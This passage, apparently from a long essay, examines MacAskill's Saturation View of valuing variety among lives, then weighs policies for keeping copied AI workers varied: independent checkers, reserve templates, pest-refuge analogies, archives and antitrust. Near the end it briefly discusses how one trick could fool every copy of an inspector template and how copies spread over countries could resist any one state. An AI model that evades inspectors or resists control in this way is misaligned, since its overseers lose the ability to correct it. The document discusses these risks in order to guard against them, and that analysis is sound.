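The same steps work for any number of people. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, satisfies both principles, and so does average utilitarianism. If minds can be copied, then under these theories a planner with fixed resources should find the kind of life that yields the most welfare per unit of computing and run only that. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether several kinds of life might tie for first place. In that case, a mixture would be as good as a monoculture, but no better.

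Another reader doubted that the copies would be so happy, since a world of duplicates offers no interesting company. A commenter on MacAskill's later post, also called *The Saturation View*, similarly suggested that relationships may be worth less between people who are exactly alike. A planner might then do best to copy whole communities. The commenter found that much less troubling, but it would still be a monoculture, with a community as the template instead of a person.

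### How the Saturation View counts lives

MacAskill imagines a map of all possible types of life or experience, with similar types close together. Each region of the map can contribute only up to a maximum value. A life adds to its own point and, more weakly, to the points around it, in proportion to its welfare. As lives accumulate in a region, its value rises towards the maximum more and more slowly. Welfare is not part of a type, so lives of the same type can go better or worse.

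Formally, the intensity at a point *s* on the map is

I(s) = Σ uᵢ × κ(d(tᵢ, s) / R(uᵢ))

Here *uᵢ* is the welfare of life *i*, *tᵢ* is its type, *d* is the distance between that type and *s*, and *R* is how far a life with that welfare reaches. The function κ equals one at the life's own type and falls to zero at the edge of its reach. The value of the world is

V = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) dμ(s) − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) dμ(s)

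The first integral covers positive welfare and the second covers suffering. *C*(*s*) is the most value available at a point *s*, μ measures the size of regions, and φ is a curve that flattens as it rises from zero towards one. The total value available over the map is finite.

MacAskill also assumes that no single type of life can reach the whole map, and that lives barely worth living can never achieve as much value as better lives, however many there are.

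*Replication Ethics (2017)* had already sketched a formula that uses a measure of distance between lives, so that a group of very similar lives has little more value than a group of identical ones. It also points out that if the space of possible lives is compact, meaning limited in a certain mathematical sense, any large enough population must contain two lives that are almost the same.

### A thousand lives and ten types

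A simplified case ignores similarity and treats types as completely separate. Suppose that a type whose lives have a total welfare of *W* contributes

50,000 × (1 − e^(−W/50,000))

This function is only an illustration. MacAskill doesn't propose this curve or the limit of 50,000 for each type.

| Population | Total welfare | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 lives at 100, all of one type | 100,000 | about 43,200 |
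| 1,000 lives at 99, spread evenly over ten types | 99,000 | about 89,800 |
| 1,000 lives at 100, spread evenly over ten types | 100,000 | about 90,600 |

The varied population at 99 scores more than twice as much as the uniform one at 100, although its total welfare is lower. The table also shows that the proof breaks down at Anonymity. Raising the varied lives from 99 to 100 increases the value, as Pareto requires, but replacing them with copies of one life then cuts the value by more than half, whereas Anonymity requires it to stay the same.

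The advantage depends heavily on the limit. With these numbers, the varied thousand would still score higher if each life had a welfare of only 46. But in a population of ten, the uniform group would score higher, by 990 to 989, because no type would be crowded enough for variety to matter.

### What a second copy is worth

In the simplified case, the first life of a type at a welfare of 100 adds 99.9 to the value of the world, an identical second life adds 99.7, and the thousandth adds about 13.5. Exact duplicates therefore have some value on the Saturation View, whereas Unification would make them worthless. Under Unification, changing the colour of one object in the background would give a copy its full value. On the Saturation View, such a trivial change makes almost no difference, because the altered life is at nearly the same point on the map.

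MacAskill prefers a version in which value rises almost in a straight line until the number of near-duplicates becomes enormous. He suggests it might take trillions of trillions of trillions of replicas to get halfway to the limit on a type's value, so a billion copied lawyers would count at almost exactly full value. This version would matter to a civilisation deciding how to fill galaxies. But someone assessing a copied workforce would have hardly any reason to object to uniformity for its own sake unless they could defend a much lower limit.

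### Whether somebody has to benefit

The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks Homogeneity is obviously better than Variety. Suppose the same people could live in either world. Moving them from Homogeneity to Variety would make some of them worse off and nobody better off. In a comment on Forethought's newsletter, Thornley asks what we could say to those who lose. He adds, following Bostrom, that we should ask how good a utopia is to live in rather than how interesting it is to look at.

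MacAskill replies that his claim concerns the pattern of value in the world, not what is good for each person. He points out that a strict Pareto principle would also deny any value to nature, art or knowledge apart from their effects on welfare. Neither this reply nor Livermore's comparison with equality will persuade someone who thinks that whatever is good must be good for somebody.

His other reply starts from choices within a single life. Most people offered a very long life would choose many kinds of wonderful experience over endless repetition of the best one, even if they could never get bored. They would be less happy at some moments, but their life as a whole would be better. If the boundaries between people have no deep moral importance, as many utilitarians believe, we should want the same variety across lives.

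The comparison is weakest for copied minds. A person with a varied life remembers some of its parts and can see how they fit together, whereas nobody lives through all the lives in Variety. One reader of *The Saturation View* tested the intuition by removing memory from the case. He would choose an amazing experience that he might already have had and forgotten over a slightly less amazing new one. People who agree with him may care about variety within a life only because they would notice it.

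### Lives far away and long ago

If near-duplicates count for less, the value of creating someone depends on who else exists, including people the choice cannot affect. Philosophers call a theory separable if it lets us ignore such people, so the Saturation View is not separable. The usual complaint, the Egyptology objection, is that we shouldn't have to study ancient Egypt to decide whether to have children. Tarsney himself has made this kind of complaint about a rival theory, objecting with Geruso and Spears in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (2023) that it lets the value of adding a life depend on other lives that seem irrelevant.

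The results can be extreme in the simplified case. Suppose 5,000 people on a distant planet live one type of life at a welfare of 100. Adding any number of further lives of that type would raise the value of the universe by at most about 2.3, so a single life with a welfare of 3 would add more if it were of a type nobody had lived. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter gives a more vivid example, in which letting one person taste the first M&M ever eaten is better than giving perfect bliss to infinitely many people, because others have already had bliss of that kind.

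MacAskill argues in the Forethought draft that such cases would be rare. Each life reaches only a tiny part of the map, so aliens very unlike us would not affect the value of our lives, and a region would need astronomical numbers of near-duplicates to fill up. He also thinks the dependence is reasonable when it occurs. If trillions of perfect replicas of an Egyptian society had already existed, that would seem a good reason to create something new instead. Chappell's *Value Holism* offers more general support by challenging the assumption that each part of a whole contributes the same value whatever else exists.

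The unaffected population may be large, however. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, note that billions of mammals and quintillions of insects and other animals have been alive at any time in the Earth's recent history, and that there may be many other biospheres. They prove that a large enough background population makes many non-separable theories behave like separable ones. Under average utilitarianism, for example, whether adding a life is good then depends on whether its welfare is above the background average.

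On the Saturation View, too, values nearly add up when a choice is small compared with what already exists, but lives of a crowded type get less weight. In the simplified case, if a type already has a total welfare of 100,000, each new life of that type counts for about 14% of what it would add to an empty world. To know these weights, a planner would need facts about distant lives that nobody can observe.

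An infinite universe poses a worse problem, because every region of the map might already be full, and then nothing we did would make any difference. MacAskill accepts that this may be our situation. He leans towards using hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely small quantities, so that another happy life would still add something. Total utilitarianism also has trouble ranking outcomes in an infinite universe. But if the universe were full everywhere, the Saturation View would settle every moral choice by infinitely small differences in value, which MacAskill intended as a tie-breaker.

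### Who draws the map

The simplified case values the varied population at 89,800 only because it counts the ten kinds of life as ten types. If a critic thinks the differences between them are trivial and counts them as one type, the population's value falls to about 43,100, slightly below the uniform population's 43,200. So which population ranks higher depends on how finely one divides kinds of life into types.

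MacAskill treats the map mainly as a mathematical structure that produces plausible judgements, and doesn't claim to have discovered its divisions. He leaves open whether an independent idea of similarity could support it. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects that a theory calibrated to its maker's intuitions will return the answers he wants. Following John Stuart Mill, it argues that people find out which lives are worth living by trying them. On this view, variety matters because it makes these discoveries possible, and a theorist can't map in advance what people have yet to learn.

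Every moral theory depends on somebody's judgements, so calibration alone is not a fault, but it means the theory can't settle a dispute between people who disagree about which differences matter. A planner whose map draws only coarse distinctions between lives might be satisfied with endless copies of one rich life that includes friendship, scholarship and art. A planner with a very fine map would also want a monk who paints only one kind of picture, and would end up collecting permutations, as a reader of Forethought's newsletter complained.

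### Rewarding people for being unusual

A commenter named Vitalik worried that the view favours inequality. If a billion people have equal, moderately good lives, extra resources might do more good if they were used to create one wealthy tycoon, because the world has none yet. MacAskill accepts that this can happen, but only if the money changes the nature of the tycoon's life, since welfare itself is not part of a type. He adds that with variety held fixed, inequality is never an improvement.

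That last claim is too strong, at least when the view is applied to whole lives. Suppose 1,000 people share one type of life at a welfare of 100, and one person has a different type of life at 200. In the simplified case, this world is worth about 43,430. If everyone instead has a welfare of 100.2 and keeps their type of life, total welfare rises by about 100 and inequality disappears, but the world's value falls to about 43,360 because welfare has moved from a rare type of life to a common one.

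MacAskill acknowledges that the view could recommend helping people with unusual lives instead of people with common lives who are worse off and would gain more. This is a major reason he leans towards counting experiences rather than lives. An ordinary person can then have an unusual experience, but people whose experiences are mostly common would still be at a disadvantage.

### Varied suffering

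Suppose Satan can either torture a vast number of people, each in a different way, or give them all the worst of those tortures. If suffering works like happiness on the map, the varied hell can be worse, even though everyone in the uniform one suffers at least as much. MacAskill finds this weakly intuitive, but many of his readers do not, and Baum and Owe leaned the other way in their example of three people in pain. MacAskill suggests that critics could treat all suffering as one type, so that varied torture would be no worse than repeated torture. But then any past suffering, however different, would make new suffering count slightly less.

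He calls the deeper difficulty cheap suffering. If the badness of suffering also has a limit, then in a world that already contains enough of it, creating one person whose life is barely worth living could outweigh adding a trillion more tortured lives. A commenter on *The Saturation View* noticed that the problem applies to existing animals too. Factory-farmed animals may suffer in very similar ways, so their suffering might count for less than people usually assume.

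A planner could instead add up suffering without a limit, as Livermore does. But happiness would still have a limit, so a tiny chance of enough suffering could outweigh a near-certain utopia. Cosmos Institute presents the choice of whether to limit suffering as a dilemma with no third option. In the Forethought draft, MacAskill calls highly negative worlds the strongest argument against his view, though he thinks any theory that caps badness and maximises expected value has a similar problem. He would make the limit on badness astronomically large, so that each copy's pain would count almost fully, even in a clan of a billion.

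### Whether the Repugnant Conclusion returns

Derek Parfit pointed out that if we add up welfare, a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than any given population of excellent ones. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion. His example of a life barely worth living consists of listening to Muzak and eating potatoes. The Saturation View can avoid the conclusion because lives like that are all much the same. In the simplified case, if they all belong to one type, their total value can never exceed 50,000, however many there are, which is less than the varied population's 89,800.

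But if barely good lives can be as varied as excellent ones, 100,000 of them at a welfare of 1, spread over ten types, are worth about 90,600 and outweigh the excellent ones. The argument therefore depends on the assumption that barely good lives can fill only part of the map. One reader of *The Saturation View* doubts this, because a brain might be capable of as many as two to the power of its number of neurons distinct experiences. MacAskill can reply that the limit applies to the total size of the region these lives reach, not to the number of types in it. He adds that some experiences, such as creative insight or a sense of the sublime, can't be only barely good. He also appeals to the repugnance of the conclusion, which makes this step of the argument partly circular.

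Lives with great joys and almost equally great pains are harder to exclude. They are barely worth living overall, yet can contain every kind of joy. If their joys vary but their pains are alike, the harm from the pains soon approaches its limit while the joys continue to add value. A commenter on *The Saturation View* argues that sufficiently complex lives of this kind bring back even the Very Repugnant Conclusion, in which the population ranked better also includes people who suffer terribly. MacAskill accepts that if experiences are what matters, his view allows a version of the Repugnant Conclusion with such mixed lives. He doesn't find that version repugnant, and is commissioning research on whether other people do.

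A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked why value should have a ceiling rather than grow like a logarithm, which flattens but never stops rising. MacAskill answers that there is only so much of the map to fill. He also has two reasons besides variety to want a ceiling. With a logarithm, a planner could always make up for lower welfare by adding enough people, and a ceiling prevents a tiny chance of an immense reward from outweighing a large and certain good.

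### Variety as a moral public good

People who agree that variety matters might still produce a monoculture. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) defines a moral public good as something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whether or not it benefits them. In its main example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each values filling it with simulations of herself a thousand times as much as filling it with something everyone cares about. Acting alone, they all choose the simulations. If they all agreed to create the shared good, each would get a million times as much of it as she could create alone, and do a thousand times better by her own standards.

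MacAskill thinks variety could be a good of this kind. Many future beings might each seek the best possible life and choose the same one, even though they would all prefer a world where different groups lived differently.

Suppose ten communities of 100 people can each choose either the best type of life, at a welfare of 100 per person, or a type of their own, at 99. Each community cares about its own members' total welfare plus 1% of the value of the whole world. If all ten choose the best life, the world is worth about 43,200 in the simplified case. If one community alone switched to its own type, it would lose 100 units of welfare and raise the world's value by about 7,500. It counts that gain as only 75, so it doesn't switch. If nine switched together, the world's value would rise by about 46,700, and each would count that as 467, more than the 100 it gave up.

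The tenth community would get the same 467 without giving anything up, so each community has a reason to let the others switch. Kleinberg and Raghavan's two firms were in a similar position, since neither wanted to be the one that kept its own recruiter. But the firms lost money by choosing alike, while the communities lose only something they value morally.

The number of people who care about variety matters too. A single owner who controlled all ten communities and had the same values would weigh a loss of 900 units of welfare against a gain of 467, and so would keep everyone in the best life. Forethought therefore recommends spreading power widely, as long as people can still coordinate, for instance through taxes.

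Coordination won't help if people have no values in common. It also may not increase spending on variety if people devote a fixed share of their resources to moral causes, regardless of what those resources can buy. If all ten communities took Thornley's side of the argument, they would have nothing to coordinate on, and each would choose the best life without regret.

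## Choosing how much variety to keep and by what means

Most work needs no policy on variety. If a copied lawyer drafts a bad lease, someone can redraft it, and a rule that made her client hire a weaker template would do more harm than good. Variety is worth some loss in quality where a single mistake does lasting harm, or where many copies failing together would interrupt something people can't do without.

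### A procedure for each task

1. Sort tasks by whether people can tolerate one failure. One late pension payment is tolerable, but a month without any pensions is not. With a leaked military secret, even one failure is too many.
2. Set a target for independent judgement in each group of tasks.
3. Work out what it would cost to reach the target, and compare this with the harm it would prevent.

Suppose a bank has three copies check each payment, and each copy misses 1% of frauds. The bank can tolerate one fraud in 10,000 getting past all three. By the common-cause formula, no more than about 1% of each checker's misses can come from a cause that affects all three. Copies of one template are unlikely to be that independent, so the bank looks for three templates that very rarely miss the same frauds in tests. If the second and third templates are 3% less productive than the first, checking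 costs about 2% more. If checking makes up 1% of the bank's wage bill, the bill rises by only 0.02%.

When the bank averages several estimates, such as forecasts of bad loans, it should set a target for the effective number of independent judges. Five templates are equivalent to 2.5 independent judges if their errors have a correlation of 0.25. At the correlation of 0.39 that Kohli measured among language models, five would be equivalent to about two, and adding similar templates would hardly help. The bank would then do better to look for one unusual template or keep some human forecasters.

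Other tasks need only a minimum number of workers still running. If a power grid can operate with 30% of its controllers, no template should run more than 70% of them. For the military secret, the target should be how many different templates must agree before the file opens.

### What a reserve is worth

Suppose one template does all the work in an economy, and its best rival is 3% less productive. Moving 20% of the workforce to the rival costs 0.20 × 0.03, or 0.6% of output a year. In return, the economy has some protection if the main template fails. The yearly value of that protection is

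value = chance of failure × years of output saved

If a failure stops the main template's copies for a year and the reserve keeps doing only its own jobs, the reserve saves about 20% of a year's output. With a 1% chance of failure a year, the expected saving is 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.2% of output a year, a third of what the reserve costs.

But suppose that without a reserve, the economy would lose five years of output while people created, trained and tested a new template. With a reserve, it would lose only one. At a 1% chance of failure, the four years saved are worth 0.01 × 4, or 4% of output a year, nearly seven times the cost. The reserve pays for itself if it saves more than 0.6 years of output, so the decision depends on whether the economy could recover quickly without it.

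Nobody knows the chance of failure, so an assessor should try several values. If the reserve would save four years of output, it is worth keeping if the chance of failure is at least 0.15% a year. If the failure would be permanent, and we count only the next 100 years of output, a chance of 0.006% a year is enough.

The reserve also has to survive whatever destroys the main template. If the two would fail together half the time, the 4% falls to 2%, and at 85% of the time the reserve only breaks even.

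A much smaller reserve might do nearly as well. The four years come from having a trained and tested template ready, and once the main template fails, its computers are free to run copies of the reserve. A reserve of 2% that covered every essential trade would reduce output by only 0.06%. Raising it to 20% would reduce output by another 0.54% a year. If the main template failed, the larger reserve would save at most a further 18% of one year's output, which is worth 0.18% a year. But a small reserve does less work, so employers would discover fewer of its flaws before they needed it.

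### The outage of June 2026

Users of AI models briefly lost a main template in 2026. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, the company had to disable both for every customer, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Its older and less powerful Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had restored access to the newer models by 1 July (Zafar, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, 2026).

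An outage of 19 days is about 5% of a year. For a firm that did all its work with Fable 5, a reserve costing 0.6% of output would pay for itself only if such outages happened more than once every nine years and the reserve could immediately take over all the work. If the reserve could keep only its own 20% share of the work going, the outages would have to happen about once every 21 months.

Opus 4.8 was already running for other customers, however, so a firm could switch to it without having paid for its own reserve. Sharing a reserve this way is cheap, but it would have failed if the order had covered all of Anthropic's models. To guard against that, a firm needed a second supplier, and to guard against a broader order, it might have needed one in another country.

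### Pest refuges as a limit on one template's share

Many American farmers already work under a rule that limits how much of one successful crop type they may plant. Bt maize and cotton have genes from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* that make the plants poisonous to certain insects. If every field were Bt, mainly resistant insects would survive to breed. Regulators therefore require these farmers to plant a "refuge" of ordinary plants nearby. Insects from the refuge mate with the resistant ones, which keeps resistance genes rare.

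The size of the refuge depends on the risk. *Insect Resistance Management for Bt Plant-Incorporated Protectants*, the US Environmental Protection Agency's guide to the rules, gives 20% for Corn Belt maize with a single toxin against moth larvae, and 50% in cotton-growing regions, where one pest feeds on both crops. For maize with two or more toxins against the same pests, the figures fall to 5% and 20%. A limit on templates could likewise be looser where a second safeguard would catch the same failure.

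The EPA considers refuges largely successful at delaying resistance. The best evidence comes from an unplanned expansion of refuges in northern China. *Refuges of conventional host plants counter dominant resistance of cotton bollworm* (Guan, Dai and colleagues, 2023) tracks a mutation that protects the bollworm against Bt cotton. The mutation's frequency rose from 0.1% in 2006 to 10% in 2016, then stopped rising. The effective refuge share grew from an average of 66% in 2007–2015 to 85% in 2016–2019, because farmers replaced cotton with more profitable crops. In a simulation that included all these refuges, the mutation's frequency reached 13% by 2020, close to the real figure. Without refuges, it passed 75% by 2007.

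Those refuges were far larger than most American farmers have to plant, and pests elsewhere have often evolved resistance to Bt crops. Guan and colleagues report that cases in which resistance made a Bt crop noticeably less effective rose from 3 in 2005 to 26 by 2020.

The biology doesn't apply to copied minds, because an attacker who has learned to trick one template won't lose that skill by meeting others. Refuges are more useful as evidence about getting people to keep variety that mainly benefits their neighbours. They work only if all the growers in an area take part, according to NC State (2026), and some growers think refuge maize is riskier or less profitable.

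Compliance varies. Goldberger, Merrill and Hurley (2005), in *Bt Corn Farmer Compliance with Insect Resistance Management Requirements*, found rates of 72% to 76% in Minnesota and Wisconsin using a comprehensive measure. In Spain in 2023, 191 of the 200 surveyed growers who had to plant a refuge said they had done so (*Assessment of the 2023 post‐market environmental monitoring report*), though growers have a reason to say they complied. In the United States, the seed companies are responsible for checking farms and punishing their own customers. A grower who breaks the rules gets a warning letter, and one who breaks them two years running can lose access to the seed.

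Companies' simpler solution was to mix ordinary seed into the bag. Seed World reports that the share of growers who planted only these blends rose from 18% in 2013 to 47% in 2014. A firm that supplies copied workers could similarly draw 5% of every client's staff from a second template, so no client would have to arrange it.

Some overuse happens because buyers misjudge their own interests. From 2014 to 2016, rootworms reduced yields by an estimated 47.5 bushels an acre in western Corn Belt states but only 8.5 in eastern ones, yet farmers in both areas planted rootworm-resistant maize at similar rates (Purdue University's *Midwestern field trials suggest overuse of rootworm-resistant corn reduces farmers’ profits* (2025)). One reason is that companies often sell their best-yielding seed with the trait already included. Beckwith estimates in *Consequences of overplanting rootworm-resistant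 maize in the US Corn Belt* that overuse cost American farmers $1.6 billion. An employer might likewise take the dominant template only because the best software comes with it. Requiring firms to sell the two separately could then add variety and save employers money.

### Archives and working reserves

Seed banks keep varieties that nobody is growing. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which opened inside a Norwegian mountain in 2008, holds duplicates of seed from collections around the world. When war in Syria cut researchers off from a major collection near Aleppo, they began withdrawing their duplicates in 2015 and regrew them in Lebanon and Morocco. They returned the first fresh seed to the vault in 2017. The archive worked, but turning stored samples into a usable collection took skilled people, land and more than a year.

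Storing a template takes far less effort than keeping it in use. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every model the company releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company for at least as long as the company exists. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, reported seeing nothing comparable from other AI labs. Anthropic describes storage as low-cost, whereas the cost of keeping models available to users rises roughly in proportion to the number of models. Its reasons concern users, research, safety and the models' possible welfare, but the stored weights could also serve as insurance against a loss of variety.

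Anthropic has also kept one old model, Claude Opus 3, available to paying users, and to developers on request, since retiring it in January 2026. Anthropic made no promise in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* to do this for every model. Opus 3 is in effect a working reserve, though customers keep using it for its character, since newer models are more capable.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest spending about 0.1% of the cost of running advanced AIs on storing them. Ideally, an owner would save each copy's full state when it stops, or at least everything needed to reconstruct that state exactly. They mainly want people to be able to revive these minds later and give them better lives. For an employer, the archive would also preserve what copies had learned on the job, which a template saved before they started does not contain. Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that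 an earlier saved state of a mind could review the effects of later changes to that mind, then approve or veto them. This could catch a harmful update but not a flaw the template had from the start.

An archive becomes less useful as jobs change and old computers disappear, and a company's promise to keep one may lapse if the company closes. Running the stored template regularly helps with the first problem, because it shows employers whether the template still works. If a fifth of the workforce ran on it for one week a year, the loss would be about 0.01% of output, plus the cost of switching.

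### Comparing the instruments

NASA's experience shows why a second supplier is useful. In 2014 the agency hired both Boeing and SpaceX to build capsules to carry astronauts. Boeing's capsule had thruster faults on its first crewed flight in 2024, and its two astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule the following March. The second supplier helped because it had a different design that was already flying.

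Antitrust law is a less direct way to preserve variety because it deals with firms rather than templates. Two competing firms may use the same template, and American law generally allows a monopoly that a firm has won by offering a better product. Windows still dominated American consumer sales in 2002, the year after an appeals court upheld a finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly. Forcing the leader to lower its fee could even reduce variety, since high fees leave room for rivals.

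Subsidies can bring in new suppliers, as state support has done for Chinese developers of open models. But the easiest way to win a subsidy for a new template may be to imitate a successful template.

| Instrument | Main cost | Best precedent | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers in critical work | Training and testing more than one template | NASA's two capsules | The suppliers share a hidden dependence |
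| Limit on one template's share | Weaker templates do some of the work | Pest refuges, with mixed results | Employers evade it, or owners rename templates |
| Antitrust | Legal costs and smaller savings from scale | Microsoft, where dominance continued | Rival firms use one template |
| Subsidies for new templates | Public money, some of it wasted | Chinese open models | Imitations of the leader get the money |
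| Working reserve | Lower productivity in the reserve's share | Opus 4.8 in June 2026 | It fails along with the main template |
| Stored archive | Storage and practice at restoring | Seed banks | Nobody can restore it in time |

The archive should come first because it costs little and keeps the other choices open. A small working reserve makes sense in trades where restoring an archive would take too long, and a second supplier makes sense where work can't stop at all. A limit on market share is harder to justify, but it suits cases where each employer's choice adds to a danger they all share, because no single employer will pay to reduce that danger.

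### How a policy can buy false variety

In the early 1980s IBM wanted a second source for the processor in its personal computer, so Intel licensed AMD to make the same chip. This protected IBM if Intel's factories couldn't deliver, but a mistake in the design would have affected both companies' chips.

A limit on templates could fail in the same way. Suppose no brand of copied worker may have more than 20% of the market, and five brands have exactly 20% each. The effective number of brands is five. If one owner sells the same template under three of those brands, the owner still complies with the rule, even though that template has 60% of the market and the effective number of templates is only about 2.3.

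Separately trained models can also be less varied than they seem. Cohen and colleagues distinguish two reasons why all the models trained on one dataset might get the same case wrong. Retraining may produce a model that gets the case right if the errors come from randomness in training, but it won't if the data lack the relevant examples.

For example, suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group that looks unusual on paper but does the job well. A random sample of 1,000 past applicants has a 37% chance of containing nobody from the group. If it contains nobody, every model trained on it might reject the group's members, whether an employer buys three models or 300. With a sample of 5,000, or five separate samples of 1,000, the chance that the group is missing altogether falls to 0.7%. A regulator who wanted independent judgement would therefore gain more by paying for new data than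 for more models trained on the old data.

One safeguard is to make sellers disclose which template and training data they use. Another is to subsidize templates that succeed on cases existing templates get wrong. Suppose the leading template fails on 500 of 10,000 test cases. A renamed version with slightly different training fails on 480 of the same cases and no others, so it gets 20 of the leader's 500 failures right. An unrelated template fails on 800 cases but gets 350 of the leader's failures right. A subsidy based on overall accuracy would go to the renamed version, while one based on correcting the leader's failures would go to the unrelated template. The test cases must stay secret, or developers will train on them. Employers must also be able to tell when to trust the unrelated template over the leader, or it won't be useful.

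### The case against intervening

The loss of output is certain, whereas the disaster may never happen. The loss may also be hard to sustain. If competition has pushed wages down to the cost of a computer, a template that is 3% less productive doesn't earn enough to cover the cost of the computer it runs on. Somebody has to make up the difference every year, and the payment will look wasteful as long as nothing goes wrong.

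Minds with different values may also find it harder to work together. Bostrom and Shulman point out that copying an AI whose goals don't refer to itself produces a population with identical motives. They would rather create minds whose preferences don't strongly conflict with others'. A policy could try to vary skills and blind spots while keeping values compatible, but this works only if designers can separate the two, and Hanson doubts they can. A reserve with exactly the same loyalties would also be a poor defence against disloyalty.

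Limits on templates are hard to enforce across borders. A country that limits the best template bears the whole burden, while its competitors share the benefit of a safer world. Firms can move their copies abroad, and Bostrom and Shulman note that a group of copies spread over several countries could withstand action by any one country. They prefer that countries act together on rules to protect digital minds, because strict rules in one place could leave the most careful developers unable to compete. The same reasoning applies to limits on templates.

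Inspectors would also need to know what was running on private computers. Bostrom and Shulman suggest sending in a digital inspector that has full access, reports only whether anyone has broken the law, and then discards its memories of the visit. That would protect legitimate secrets, but every country would have to trust the inspector. If all the inspectors were copies of one template, a trick that fooled one could hide an illegal clan anywhere.

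A policy can also preserve templates that ought to disappear. If the law guaranteed every existing template 5% of the jobs in its trade, a hospital might have to keep an incompetent surgeon's clan, and a cruelly docile template would keep its market. A better rule would reserve the 5% for any template that passes a competence test and makes its mistakes on different cases from the leading template, and would let new candidates compete for the place every few years.

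Archiving a template is safer than running it because a stored template does nothing, but a thief could still run it. An owner can keep a dangerous template for research by encrypting the file and dividing the key among several custodians. A human template needs a further safeguard, since the person it came from may not want anyone to run another copy.
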